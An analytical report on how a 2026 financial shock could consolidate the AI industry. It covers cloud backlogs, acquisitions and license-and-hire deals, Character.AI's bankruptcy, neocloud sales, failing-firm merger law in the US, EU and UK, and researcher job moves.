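The three big cloud companies each have a backlog of revenue that customers have contracted to pay. Microsoft's is $677 billion and Alphabet's is $567.7 billion. Amazon's is $578 billion, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026). These contracts are the companies' main justification for building so much, and a large part of them comes from OpenAI and Anthropic.

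The companies don't publish a full breakdown, but a rough estimate is possible from AIStockWire's count of signed AI contracts, which is about $300 billion at Microsoft and $248 billion at Amazon. If the two developers account for 89 percent of the contracts at each company, as they do overall, they make up almost 40 percent of each company's backlog. The true share may be lower, because some contracts state only a maximum. At Alphabet, Anthropic's minimum payments alone come to about a fifth of the backlog.

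Amazon is particularly exposed because its cloud business earned $17.8 billion of its $28.1 billion operating income in the third quarter. If AI developers provided a fifth of the cloud unit's $46 billion quarterly revenue and stopped paying, Amazon would lose about $9 billion a quarter, or $37 billion a year, before any savings on electricity and staff. It could then fund only about 60 percent of its planned 2026 spending on its own, down from 76 percent.

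Alphabet has more protection because Search, YouTube and its other consumer services earned $39.2 billion in the quarter, compared with $11.1 billion for its cloud unit. Microsoft sells business software to companies that would need it with or without an AI boom. Meta has no large cloud business, so it would lose little directly if OpenAI failed. An advertising slump would hurt it much more, because it gets most of its revenue from advertising.

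### What would each kind of shock do to them?

If lenders withdrew while customers and shareholders stayed, the four companies could keep scaling. Microsoft could continue on its own cash, and the other three could sell shares, use savings or let their spending level off. They would also have less competition for chips and power from neoclouds that could no longer borrow. The consolidation view's premise holds best in this kind of shock, although growth would be slower than planned if credit stayed tight beyond 2027.

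A fall in share prices alone would do less damage, except perhaps at Meta. The companies could borrow instead of selling shares, and their customers would keep paying. But lenders might see the fall as a warning. If the companies could neither borrow nor sell shares, Amazon would have to make the largest cuts, because it has the biggest gap between its cash and its planned spending.

A fall in customer demand is the shock most likely to stop the largest technology companies from scaling. It would reduce their cash and weaken their credit, but above all it would remove their reason to build. A company with $180 billion a year in operating cash flow can afford to fill data centers with chips that nobody rents, but its directors would struggle to justify doing so. The companies would probably finish what they had already contracted for and order much less after that.

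Even then, Alphabet and Meta could use more compute to train frontier models without buying more chips. Both run frontier labs (Meta released its first frontier model, Muse Wonder, in October), and Epoch AI doubts that those labs use even half of their companies' compute. If cloud customers left, Google could give the idle chips to DeepMind. Amazon and Microsoft have mostly relied on OpenAI and Anthropic for frontier models, so they would benefit less from spare chips unless they also acquired a developer or hired its researchers.

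## How do large companies absorb weaker AI developers and computing providers?

A company can acquire a rival's researchers, models or chips without buying the whole rival. It can choose among several kinds of deal, which differ in who gets paid and what is left of the smaller company.

In a full purchase, the buyer takes over everything, including debts and lawsuits. Staff, models and chips all pass to the new owner, which can keep or cut them, and investors exchange their shares for cash or for shares in the buyer. SpaceX bought Anysphere, the startup behind the coding tool Cursor, in this way in August 2026. It paid with $60 billion of its own shares, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*. Cursor already had customers but wanted more compute. The sale gave it access to what it called "the largest fleet of GPUs in the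 world", according to Sunil (2026), *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*. (GPUs are the most common type of AI chip.)

In a license-and-hire deal, a large company hires a startup's key staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. The startup usually keeps the right to use its own models and passes much of the fee on to its investors. It also keeps its chips or chip rentals, though it needs fewer of them if it stops training models. It is left with some cash and its remaining employees, but without most of the people who built its technology. Large companies like these deals because they can close them in days, usually without waiting for merger approval. However, regulators have examined several of them afterward.

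A minority stake with a supply contract, such as Amazon's arrangement with Anthropic, changes the least. The developer keeps its staff and models, and its investors keep their shares, though these become a somewhat smaller percentage of the company. The developer gets money and chips in return for years of payments. The supplier doesn't control the developer, but it would be well placed to take it over later because it already runs the developer's models and knows how promptly the developer pays.

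The last option is to wait for bankruptcy and buy only the useful assets. A US court can approve a sale in which the buyer doesn't take on the old debts. The proceeds go to creditors, and shareholders usually get nothing. Models are sold like other property. Rented chips go back to their owners unless the buyer takes over the rental contract, and employees keep their jobs only if the buyer chooses to hire them.

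### The main deals of 2024 to 2026

Most of the prices below come from press reports, because the companies rarely published their terms. The earlier valuation is the value investors gave the whole company in a previous funding round.

| Buyer and target | Date | Price | Earlier valuation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection (chatbots) | March 2024 | $650 million | $4 billion | Most staff joined Microsoft; Inflection turned to business software |
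| Amazon and Adept (AI agents) | June 2024 | About $330 million | About $1 billion | About two-thirds of staff joined Amazon; Adept stopped training large models |
| Google and Character.AI (chatbots) | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | $1 billion | Founders joined Google; the company went bankrupt in October 2026 |
| Meta and Scale AI (training data) | June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49 percent | $13.8 billion | Scale's chief executive joined Meta; Scale cut 14 percent of its staff a month later |
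| Google and Windsurf (coding tools) | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | $1.25 billion | Leaders and some researchers joined Google; the startup Cognition bought the rest within days |
| Nvidia and Groq (AI chips) | December 2025 | $20 billion | $6.9 billion | Founder and most staff joined Nvidia; Groq kept its cloud business |
| SpaceX and xAI (frontier models) | February 2026 | $250 billion in shares | $230 billion | xAI became part of SpaceX |
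| SpaceX and Cursor (coding tools) | August 2026 | $60 billion in shares | $29.3 billion | Cursor became a SpaceX subsidiary |

Only xAI was a frontier developer when its deal closed. But Inflection, Adept and Character.AI had all trained their own large models and largely stopped after their deals, so these deals left fewer companies trying to reach the frontier.

### Were these deals rescues?

Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's deal with Adept were at least partly rescues, judging by a rough comparison of each price with the startup's earlier valuation. Microsoft paid about a sixth of Inflection's valuation, and Amazon paid about a third of Adept's. Some discount is normal because a license is worth less than a whole company, but both startups would have needed far more money to keep training large models.

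The xAI deal may have been one too. SpaceX paid only 9 percent more than xAI's earlier valuation, and xAI was reportedly burning about $1 billion a month. But Elon Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what an outside buyer would have paid.

In the other five deals, the price implied a value roughly two to three times the company's earlier valuation. The buyers were competing for scarce people and products, since buyers don't pay that much for companies about to run out of money. The competition was most visible at Windsurf, which OpenAI had agreed to buy for about $3 billion. When that deal fell through, Google hired Windsurf's leaders and Cognition bought the rest of the company, all within a few days.

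In a bust, fewer buyers would have money and sellers would be more desperate. A large company has little reason to pay $2 billion for a license if the startup is about to miss payroll and its researchers are already looking for jobs. Deals would probably look more like Inflection's, with investors recovering part of their money, and some startups would find no buyer until they were bankrupt. The boom deals are therefore good evidence that large companies can absorb a team quickly, but a poor guide to what they would pay in a bust or how many teams they would want.

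A shock would also make takeovers harder for buyers that pay in shares. When SpaceX announced the Cursor purchase in June, its shares were more than 56 percent above their $135 IPO price, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*. At $135, the same purchase would have required about 56 percent more shares. Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026) reports that in April SpaceX had secured the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it. If its listing had gone badly, SpaceX could have paid the $10 billion and left Cursor independent.

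The smallest companies will probably fail or be acquired first. AlixPartners consultants interviewed in Fierce Network's *Frenzied investment in AI is headed toward mass consolidation* point out that many AI startups use language models they don't own and serve a single purpose, which makes their products easy to copy. The article predicts that these startups will fail or sell themselves before the neoclouds do, and that the largest AI companies will consolidate several years later, if at all.

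### What happened to Character.AI?

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI, which trained its own models to play invented characters that users could talk to. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license the technology, according to AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process, Proposes to Sell Some Assets to Disney* (2026). Both founders returned to Google with about 30 of Character.AI's roughly 130 employees. Much of the money bought out investors at about two and a half times the earlier valuation, and the remaining employees became the main owners. Character.AI said it would use other developers' models more.

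Two months later, the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company, and other families also sued. Google was also a defendant, although it had not bought the company. The two companies settled several of the cases in January 2026.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with estimated liabilities of $50 million to $100 million. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It filed five days after AI shares and bonds fell around the world, but it was already in difficulty. Disney, for instance, had signed an agreement with it in September that involved paying for services in advance, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

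Character.AI's bankruptcy is weak evidence about the economics of AI in general. The company was selling entertainment to a young audience while fighting lawsuits over children's deaths, and Anthropic had a positive cash flow in the same autumn. Koebler (2026) draws a much broader conclusion in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, noting that the company had made its product worse and was still burning cash, which is fair criticism of that one business.

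Character.AI's bankruptcy sale took less than two months. Disney opened the bidding with $20 million for a license to some of the company's technology. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that a newly formed company called Smirks and Pangs offered $10 million for the platform itself, and that a judge made Character.AI reveal that the New York investment firm Octave Advisors was behind it. Forty-two attorneys general tried to block the sale, saying the data included private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belonged to minors.

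By the end of the auction on December 1, Smirks and Pangs had raised its offer to just over $32 million. Of this, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs would get the brand, apps, models and accounts of users 18 and over. Disney won its license and some of Character.ai's legal claims for the original $20 million. Both sales still needed court approval at a hearing on December 7 and 8, and Character.ai expected to complete them around December 31, according to its *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

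The two bids total about $52 million, or 2 percent of what Google had paid for a license. Google's payment also brought it the founders and their research team, so the two amounts are not fully comparable. Still, the sale might not repay all the creditors, and if it doesn't, the employees who became owners in 2024 would get nothing for their shares.

Google's deal alone didn't cause Character.AI's bankruptcy, since lawsuits and running costs might have bankrupted it anyway. But the deal took away the people most able to build something new. Frontier research lost little from the bankruptcy, because the company's leading researchers had already been at Google for two years.

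### Who would buy a neocloud?

Gartner forecasts that more than 80 percent of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030, *AI infrastructure spending* reports (Dina, 2026). Gartner attributes this to cost pressure and the neoclouds' similar business models. "All of them want to be the full-stack", its analyst Will Sommer said, meaning that each wants to sell software and services as well as rent out chips.

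AlixPartners consultant Andrej Danis gives a similar reason in the Fierce Network article. Neoclouds pay more than hyperscalers for money, land and energy, so they do well only while computing power is scarce. If rents for computing power keep falling as they did in November 2026, neoclouds will lose the advantage that scarcity gives them.

The 80 percent figure refers to companies, not chips, so it could come true even if a few independent survivors kept most neocloud chips. In June 2026, Gartner predicted that neoclouds would take 20 percent of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, or about $53 billion a year. The two forecasts are compatible, because CoreWeave's revenue is already running at nearly $15 billion a year and four companies of that size could earn the whole $53 billion. However, few neocloud takeovers had happened by December 2026, so the 80 percent figure is mostly a judgment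 about costs.

Hyperscalers are the most obvious buyers because they can borrow more cheaply. A hyperscaler that refinanced CoreWeave's debt at half the interest rate would save about $1.7 billion a year without changing anything in the data centers.

Nvidia has a reason to keep neoclouds in business, since they buy its chips and don't design their own. In October CoreWeave's shares rebounded after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke up for the company, Mills reports. But if Nvidia bought a large neocloud, it would compete with the hyperscalers, its biggest customers. Utilities and infrastructure funds might also buy neoclouds. Nandlall (2026) argues in *What will an AI crash look like?* that a crash could leave them cheap assets to use in the next phase of growth. They would probably want the buildings and power connections, which last for decades, more than the chips.

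Neoclouds could also buy each other, but they would have trouble paying. In July 2025, CoreWeave agreed to buy the data center owner Core Scientific for about $9 billion in shares. CoreWeave's share price then fell, which lowered the value of the offer, and Core Scientific's shareholders rejected it in October.

### Why are neoclouds hard to sell?

Anyone buying all of CoreWeave would have to deal with its $42.7 billion of debt. Bonds from risky companies usually let their owners demand repayment at 101 cents on the dollar if the company changes hands. One of CoreWeave's bonds was trading at 79.25 cents. If that bond includes the usual term, a buyer would have to pay bondholders who demanded repayment about $218 million more than the market price for every $1 billion of face value, and would get no extra chips for the money.

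A buyer might therefore wait for bankruptcy, when it could buy the assets without taking on the old bonds. But another bidder may act first, and customers may leave in the meantime.

A neocloud's customer contracts can be worth more than its chips. A contract signed at 2025 prices is valuable after the price of renting computing power has fallen, and US bankruptcy law generally lets a company transfer it to a buyer that can show it will deliver. The law also lets the company drop bad contracts, such as a 15-year lease on a data center it no longer needs, and limits what the landlord can claim. But a customer may be able to cancel if capacity arrives late, as Anthropic can with Nscale, and a neocloud that is running out of money is likely to deliver late.

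Some customers would also object to a rival owning their supplier. After Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, OpenAI and Google cut back their work with Scale because they didn't want a company partly owned by a rival handling their data. If Google bought a neocloud that serves OpenAI, OpenAI might try to leave for the same reason.

### What happens to chips that lenders seize?

CoreWeave keeps many of its chips in separate subsidiaries, each with its own loan and customer contracts. If a subsidiary defaults, its lenders can take the chips, but these lenders are banks and investment funds that don't know how to run a data center. They could hire another company to operate the chips, sell them in place, or remove them and sell them elsewhere.

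The lenders would have strong reason to keep the chips running. Danis calls AI chips "perishables" that last only two or three years. If a chip loses its value evenly over three years, each idle month costs the lenders almost 3 percent of its original price. Over the six years Alphabet assumes for its servers, the loss is about 1.4 percent a month. Moving the chips would mean losing months of rent and finding a site with enough power and cooling. So where a customer like Meta is still paying, the lenders do best to leave everything in place and collect the payments.

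Chips without a paying customer are more likely to end up with a new user. Gartner (2026) estimates that owners could have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending by the end of 2030 because the assets can't earn back their cost. A buyer that pays 40% of the original price for such chips can make money at rents too low to cover the first owner's costs. A frontier developer with cash could therefore add computing capacity cheaply by buying them.

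When a large company buys a failed computing provider, it gains chips, but the industry's total stays the same. If a hyperscaler spends $20 billion on a failed neocloud, it has $20 billion less for new chips, although the lenders it repays could lend the money to someone else. Such acquisitions could therefore speed up the strongest developers while slowing the growth of the industry's total compute.

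### Is OpenAI too large to absorb?

OpenAI's latest valuation is $1.25 trillion, about 20 times the price of Cursor, and nobody could pay that in cash. If Alphabet, worth about $3.4 trillion after its October fall, bought OpenAI with new shares at that valuation, OpenAI's owners would hold about 27 percent of the combined company. If a severe shock cut OpenAI's valuation to $400 billion, they would hold about 11 percent. A purchase at the lower valuation would still be very large, but it would be possible if regulators allowed it.

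OpenAI's ongoing costs are a bigger obstacle to a buyer than its purchase price. A buyer would take on its compute contracts and its expected cash burn. In 2027, that cash burn would add about a fifth to the outside funding that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta may already need combined. A buyer could save money by cutting OpenAI's training, but the acquisition would then slow progress as well as reduce the number of developers.

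A buyer also can't take over OpenAI against its board's wishes, because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors. In February 2025, the board rejected a $97.4 billion bid from a group led by Musk.

If OpenAI failed, other companies would be more likely to divide it up than to buy it whole. Its suppliers could rent its data centers to someone else, and rivals could hire its researchers. Microsoft would have a head start because an October 2025 agreement gives it rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. It could hire the research team without paying for a license or taking on OpenAI's compute contracts.

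### Would Anthropic or SpaceX be buyers?

Anthropic has roughly $228 billion available after its listing and can now also pay for acquisitions with publicly traded shares. It has made few acquisitions so far, and its first, of the software toolmaker Bun in December 2025, was small. Its compute commitments are also a reason to be careful about taking on another company's losses.

A neocloud would be a better acquisition for Anthropic than a rival developer. Anthropic has plenty of researchers and customers, but is short of computing power and wants more infrastructure of its own. Repaying all of CoreWeave's debt would use about a fifth of Anthropic's $228 billion, before paying CoreWeave's shareholders anything. Buying part of a neocloud from its lenders would be cheaper, and Anthropic could start using the chips as soon as existing customers' contracts ended, instead of waiting about two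 years for a new data center.

SpaceX, by contrast, already has chips to spare, so it would gain more from buying a company with customers or researchers, as it did with Cursor. But it paid for both of its 2026 acquisitions with shares, and its other businesses need its cash. In a shock that hit only lenders, SpaceX could keep using shares to buy companies. If share prices fell as well, Anthropic's cash would make it the stronger bidder.

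## Would competition law stop the takeover of a failing AI developer?

Even a buyer with plenty of cash may need competition authorities to accept the deal. In a merger review, an authority compares competition after the merger with what would probably happen without it. The European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can block a harmful merger themselves, while the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually have to ask a court to stop it.

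The failing-firm defense is the argument that a merger does not harm competition because the target would have left the market anyway. A buyer needs it only if the merger would otherwise be illegal. The defense rarely succeeds, and it would probably fail if the AI developer had another serious bidder. It would have a better chance if the financial shock had driven the other bidders away.

### The American test

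In 1940 the only two daily newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, agreed to set their prices jointly and pool their profits. One of them, the *Citizen*, had been losing about $23,550 a year. When the government sued, the owners argued that the *Citizen* had been a failing company. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States* (1969) rejected the argument, because one of the *Citizen*'s owners had been prepared to cover its losses for a while and nobody had tried to sell it. Under that decision, companies that use the defense have to prove three things:

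- The target faces a grave probability of business failure.
- Its prospects of reorganizing in bankruptcy are dim or nonexistent.
- The proposed buyer is the only available purchaser.

The FTC and Justice Department adopted the same elements in their 2023 merger guidelines. The agencies look for evidence that the target made a real effort to find other buyers, and they count any offer above liquidation value as a reasonable alternative. Liquidation value is the most the target's assets could sell for outside the market where it competes.

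The second Trump administration kept the 2023 merger guidelines (The Global Legal Post). FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson argued that businesses and courts benefit from stable rules (JD Supra, *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect*). In January 2026, an FTC lawyer said the agency was using the guidelines to assess AI mergers (Brown, 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*). New guidelines probably wouldn't change the failing-firm defense much, because its elements come from the Supreme Court.

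A company that isn't about to fail can make a weaker argument. In *United States v. General Dynamics Corp.* (1974), the government objected to a merger of coal producers because of their large share of past production. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed the merger because one of the producers had too little coal left to compete for new contracts, so its past production overstated its future strength.

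A lack of chips could matter in an AI merger case as a lack of available coal reserves did in *United States v. General Dynamics*. A developer might have many users today but no chips to train its next model, so its current market share would be a misleading guide to its future strength. The buyer could argue this without proving that nobody else wanted the developer. But a developer can rent more chips once it gets funding, whereas a mine can't replace the coal it has extracted. Courts have been skeptical of mergers justified only by financial weakness, and Constantine Cannon's *A Weakened Firm Defense Can Be Strong* describes the case law as sparse.

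### The European test

The European Commission also has three conditions: financial trouble would soon force the target out of the market if nobody took it over, no other purchase would do less harm to competition, and the target's assets would inevitably leave the market without the merger.

The conditions for the failing-firm defense go back to *Kali und Salz*, a case about a German potash producer that wanted to merge with a failing East German rival. The Commission cleared the merger in 1993, and the European Court of Justice later accepted the defense in principle. The Commission has accepted it only three times since then, according to *Reflections on the European Commission's draft Merger Guidelines* (Shin and Stenimachitis, 2026).

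One of those cases shows how much the failing-firm defense depends on evidence. In January 2011 the Commission blocked a merger of two Greek airlines in *Olympic/ Aegean Airlines* (2011). The airlines hadn't formally used the defense, but the Commission considered it anyway. It found no convincing evidence that Olympic was falling far short of its budget or that its only shareholder was considering withdrawing support, according to Mondaq's *Commission again authorizes acquisition on failing firm grounds*. It also thought other buyers might want Olympic's brand and assets.

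Aegean tried again to buy Olympic in 2013, when the two airlines together had 90 percent of the seats on Greek domestic flights. By then Olympic's owner had stopped supporting the airline. Centre for Aviation's *Aegean Airlines' acquisition of Olympic* reports that the Commission found no other credible buyer for Olympic, its assets or its brand. Aegean had offered to cap fares and sublease aircraft to new competitors, but the Commission approved the merger without requiring either.

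A large AI developer would have trouble proving that its backers were no longer willing to fund it. If Amazon or Nvidia were still willing to invest in OpenAI, for instance, the Commission would have good reason to doubt that OpenAI was failing. A backer that wanted to buy the developer could weaken its own failing-firm defense by offering the developer a loan.

The Commission can also apply the test to one division of a larger company. Under the draft guidelines it published in April 2026, it would consider whether the parent can no longer afford to support the division or no longer has a reason to. A decision to close an underperforming business isn't enough. If SpaceX wanted to sell xAI to a large competitor, it would therefore need better evidence than a statement from Elon Musk that he no longer wanted to fund it.

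The European Commission adopted its final merger guidelines on December 7, 2026, in the biggest overhaul of its merger rules in two decades, according to Naharnet's *EU eases merger rules to help firms take on US, Chinese rivals* (2026). The guidelines apply to mergers notified after January 1, 2027, and give more weight to long-term gains in innovation and investment. The Commission can still block harmful mergers, B.T.'s *EU åbner for større virksomhedsfusioner for at konkurrere globalt* (2026) reports.

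The failing-firm defense may not become any easier to use. In the April draft, the Commission kept all three conditions and added that a temporary shortage of cash doesn't make a company a failing firm. It slightly loosened the condition on assets, which would be met if the assets stopped playing a competitive role or if the buyer would gain the target's market share anyway. If the final wording is similar, a developer that couldn't borrow for a few months wouldn't qualify.

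### The British test

The CMA asks whether the target would probably have left the market, "through failure or otherwise", and, if so, whether any other buyer for the company or its assets would have done less harm to competition. The words "or otherwise" cover an owner that closes a business for strategic reasons even though it could afford to keep it open.

The CMA accepts the failing-firm defense more readily than the Commission does. Shin and Stenimachitis count six mergers that the CMA cleared on this basis between 2024 and June 2026, and one from 2020 to 2023. Several were in small markets, so they are limited evidence of how the CMA would treat a frontier developer. *The European Commission's consultation on draft new Merger Guidelines* (AlixPartners, 2026) notes that the CMA can also take into account that a target would have survived as a weaker competitor.

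### How would the tests apply to a developer with six months of cash?

A hypothetical frontier developer has $6 billion in cash and burns $1 billion a month. A hyperscaler with its own frontier models offers $15 billion for it. A smaller rival offers $4 billion and has the money ready. The developer's assets would sell for about $1 billion outside the AI market.

| Question | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | The invented developer |
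|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it about to leave the market? | Grave probability of failure | Financial trouble would soon force it out | Likely exit, for any reason | Probably yes |
| Could it reorganize? | Prospects must be dim or nonexistent | No successful reorganization, in the April draft | Bears on whether it would exit | Unclear |
| Is there a less harmful buyer? | There must be no other available purchaser | There must be no less harmful alternative | There must be no less harmful buyer for the company or its assets | Yes, the smaller rival |
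| Would its assets leave the market? | No separate requirement | Yes, or the April draft's alternatives | No separate requirement | Probably not |

The rival's offer is $3 billion above liquidation value, so the US agencies would count it as a reasonable alternative and reject the failing-firm defense. The defense would probably fail in Europe and Britain too. The hyperscaler's extra $11 billion would help the developer's owners and creditors, but it isn't part of the test.

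This element matters most because the developer will lose its independence whichever offer it accepts, but if the smaller rival buys it, the hyperscaler will face a stronger competitor. The Supreme Court reasoned the same way in the Tucson case, saying that with another purchaser "a unit in the competitive system would be preserved".

A high offer can be a reason for suspicion, since a dominant company may pay extra to get rid of a competitor. AlixPartners points out that a high price may also have an innocent explanation, such as savings that only one buyer could make. For example, a hyperscaler might run the developer's models more cheaply on its own chips.

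A smaller buyer can harm competition more than a larger one. An authority might prefer a hyperscaler with no frontier models to a smaller bidder that was the developer's closest competitor.

Whether the developer could be reorganized is harder to judge. Bankruptcy would let it escape compute contracts it couldn't afford, and those contracts might be the main reason it was failing. In a 1969 newspaper case, the Supreme Court noted that companies often came out of bankruptcy as strong competitors. But an AI developer in bankruptcy may lose its researchers within weeks, whereas a newspaper can keep its printing press.

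Now suppose the rival was relying on a loan and its lenders pull out. The hyperscaler would then be the only bidder, and the American case would depend on whether the developer could reorganize. The CMA would probably accept the defense. The European Commission might still reject it, because other AI companies would rent the developer's chips and hire its staff, so the assets would stay in the market.

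AlixPartners objects to this last result. The Commission's condition is met if only one competitor remains, because the failing company's customers must go to it. It may not be met if several remain, because the customers would spread out among them, even though the market would be more competitive after the merger. *Somewhere Over the Rainbow*, an essay on the European draft, proposes asking whether the target's ability to compete, including its teams and know-how, would survive. An authority that took this approach would be more likely to allow the hyperscaler's purchase, since a research team scattered across five companies is no longer a competitor.

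A credit shock would therefore make the defense more likely to succeed, because it would weaken developers and remove the smaller bidders that could have bought them. The consolidation view depends partly on the largest companies facing both fewer legal obstacles and fewer competing offers.

### Could a buyer avoid the test altogether?

The hyperscaler could instead propose a license-and-hire deal. Authorities in several countries have examined such deals, but all of the main ones from 2024 to 2026 went ahead.

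The most important decision so far came in September 2024, when the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ruled on Microsoft's deal with Inflection. The CMA found that hiring most of Inflection's team and licensing its technology amounted to a merger, even though Microsoft hadn't bought the company. It cleared the deal after an initial review because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had very few British users and had struggled to gain more. Microsoft therefore didn't need the failing-firm defense. A similar deal with a leading frontier developer would be much more likely to raise concerns.

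Other European authorities agreed that the deal was a merger but couldn't review it. A court ruling in another case limited when the European Commission could accept member states' requests to review a merger. The member states that had asked it to review this deal then withdrew their requests, and the Commission dropped the matter. Germany's competition authority concluded in November 2024 that it lacked jurisdiction because Inflection did too little business in Germany.

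Large companies have found it even easier to form partnerships. The CMA decided that it couldn't review Amazon's or Google's investments in Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided the same about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, concluding that Microsoft had significant influence over OpenAI but hadn't gained control of it.

In January 2025 FTC staff published a report on the same three partnerships. They found that the cloud companies had received rights such as shares of revenue and a say in some of the developers' decisions, and that the developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' computing. The staff warned that such terms could limit other companies' access to compute and engineers, make it expensive for developers to switch suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. They didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law.

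These terms could affect a later takeover. If one cloud company already hosts a developer's models and data and has special rights, other potential buyers may decide not to bid. The cloud company could then more easily show that it was the only available purchaser. An authority that wanted to keep other buyers interested would have to examine the partnership long before the developer ran short of money.

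According to press reports, the FTC has also opened inquiries into Microsoft's deal with Inflection and Amazon's with Adept, and the Justice Department has examined Google's deal with Character.AI. In January 2026 Ferguson said the FTC would look at whether companies were using such deals to avoid merger review. But an authority that objects to a license-and-hire deal has few good remedies, because it could cancel the license but can't order researchers to return to a startup that has run out of money.

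### Is review faster in bankruptcy?

A failing developer can run out of cash before a merger review ends. The European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* records that on February 28, 2013, Aegean notified the Commission of its second attempt to buy Olympic, and that it didn't make the failing-firm argument until August 24. The Commission approved the deal on October 9, more than seven months after the notification. The hypothetical developer would have run out of cash by then.

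US merger review is faster for many sales in bankruptcy. Buyers normally have to wait 30 days after notifying the antitrust agencies of a large deal before completing it, but only 15 days if they are buying assets from a bankrupt company with the court's approval. If the agencies ask for more information, the final waiting period is 10 days after they receive it instead of 30, though gathering the information can still take months.

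The legal standard is the same in bankruptcy, so a fast review doesn't guarantee approval. But a bankruptcy auction helps answer the central question by showing who else wanted the company and how much they would pay. The owners of the Tucson *Citizen* had no such evidence. The auction would support the failing-firm defense if there was only one bidder, but a second bidder might defeat it.

If a competition authority is likely to sue to block a hyperscaler's $15 billion offer, creditors may prefer $4 billion from a buyer that can close in three weeks. If they accepted the larger offer, they could spend months paying to keep the developer running and then lose the sale.

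Small sales don't go through this process. In 2026 the general threshold for notifying US authorities was $133.9 million, and both Character.AI sales in December were far below it.

In Europe, a buyer can ask the Commission for permission to take control before the review is finished. The Commission gave UBS that permission in 2023 for its rescue of Credit Suisse. An AI developer could make a similar request, but it would find it harder to show that a delay of a few weeks would cause serious harm outside the company.

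### Should authorities be more lenient in a crisis?

Supporters of leniency argue that blocking a merger can destroy what the authority wants to protect. The competition consultants Shin and Stenimachitis cite the first Aegean decision. The Commission blocked Aegean's takeover of Olympic in 2011, but Olympic's finances kept getting worse, and the Commission allowed the takeover less than three years later. AlixPartners adds that a merger can keep a failing company's capacity in use. For an AI developer, this could mean that the research team stays together and customers keep their service.

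*Somewhere Over the Rainbow* points out that investors fund risky startups partly because a larger company may buy them later. If authorities blocked too many takeovers, there might be fewer new AI developers.

The essay proposes a wider defense for companies that aren't close to bankruptcy but can't survive on their own in the long run. The evidence would include persistent losses, declining demand, dependence on outside support and an inability to pay for necessary investment. This seems risky for AI. OpenAI loses money and depends on investors, so it already shows two of these signs, although its revenue has grown quickly. An authority would need to be very confident that it could distinguish a company that can't survive on its own from one that is spending heavily to grow.

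Leniency also might not produce many rescues. According to research that Shin and Stenimachitis cite, healthy companies would often rather see a failing rival close than buy it, because that reduces competition more. If the developer owes a hyperscaler years of payments, the hyperscaler has more reason to buy it, but one that mainly competes with the developer may just wait for it to close.

The strongest reason for strictness is that a merger can last much longer than the shortage of money that prompted it. AI borrowing collapsed in September 2026 and recovered in November. If an authority had approved a takeover in October because a developer couldn't borrow, the developer would have permanently lost its independence over a problem that lasted about two months. In Scherer's airline example, too, the mergers outlasted the crisis that justified them.

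Supporters of leniency also have an interest in the outcome. Shin and Stenimachitis, who criticize the European test, work for Compass Lexecon, which, like AlixPartners, advises companies on mergers. Both firms' clients would benefit from a looser test, though this doesn't make the criticism wrong.

Wheeler wants regulators to act before a bust. In a January 2026 speech to the European Parliament, published by Brookings as *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), he favored rules that would prevent a few companies from controlling access to data, compute and models. The rules would, for example, let customers move their data between services and let competitors get essential inputs on equal terms.

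A common objection to such rules is that companies will build fewer data centers if they have to share them with competitors. AEI's argument that larger companies often do more research also goes against Wheeler's approach, at least if the goal is faster progress. Equal access also wouldn't save a developer that can't pay for compute at any price.

Guaranteed access to compute on equal terms could, however, make a smaller buyer more credible. The hypothetical rival has $4 billion to buy the failing developer, but it also needs chips to run the combined company's models. If the hyperscaler that lost the bidding could refuse to supply them, or charge the rival more than other customers, an authority might doubt that the rival would last. This guarantee would make the rival's offer a realistic alternative and give the authority a stronger reason to reject the hyperscaler's bid.

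## Where would AI researchers go in a downturn?

In a downturn, AI researchers might move to large established companies, scatter among new ones, or leave AI. The consolidation view assumes that most would go to the large companies, which need people as well as chips to keep scaling. A competition authority can block the sale of an AI developer, but it can't stop the developer's researchers from resigning and joining the would-be buyer one at a time.

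### Do job seekers avoid startups in a downturn?

*Flight to Safety* (Bernstein, Townsend and Xu, 2020) studied job searches at the start of the pandemic on AngelList Talent, a hiring platform for startups and other private companies. The data include every search by almost 179,000 US users from February to May 2020. This makes it possible to compare the same person's searches before and after March 13, when the United States declared a state of emergency.

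After that date, the average size of the companies a person searched for rose by 29 percent, and people became 20 percent more likely to look for employers with more than 500 staff. They also lowered the minimum salary they would accept and considered more kinds of work, which suggests they were willing to give up a lot for a safer job. Nothing similar happened in the same months of 2019.

Startups with fewer than 50 employees received 21 percent fewer applications for each job, while larger companies saw no decline. The small startups also asked to talk to 45 percent fewer applicants, and these requests are the closest measure of hiring in the data.

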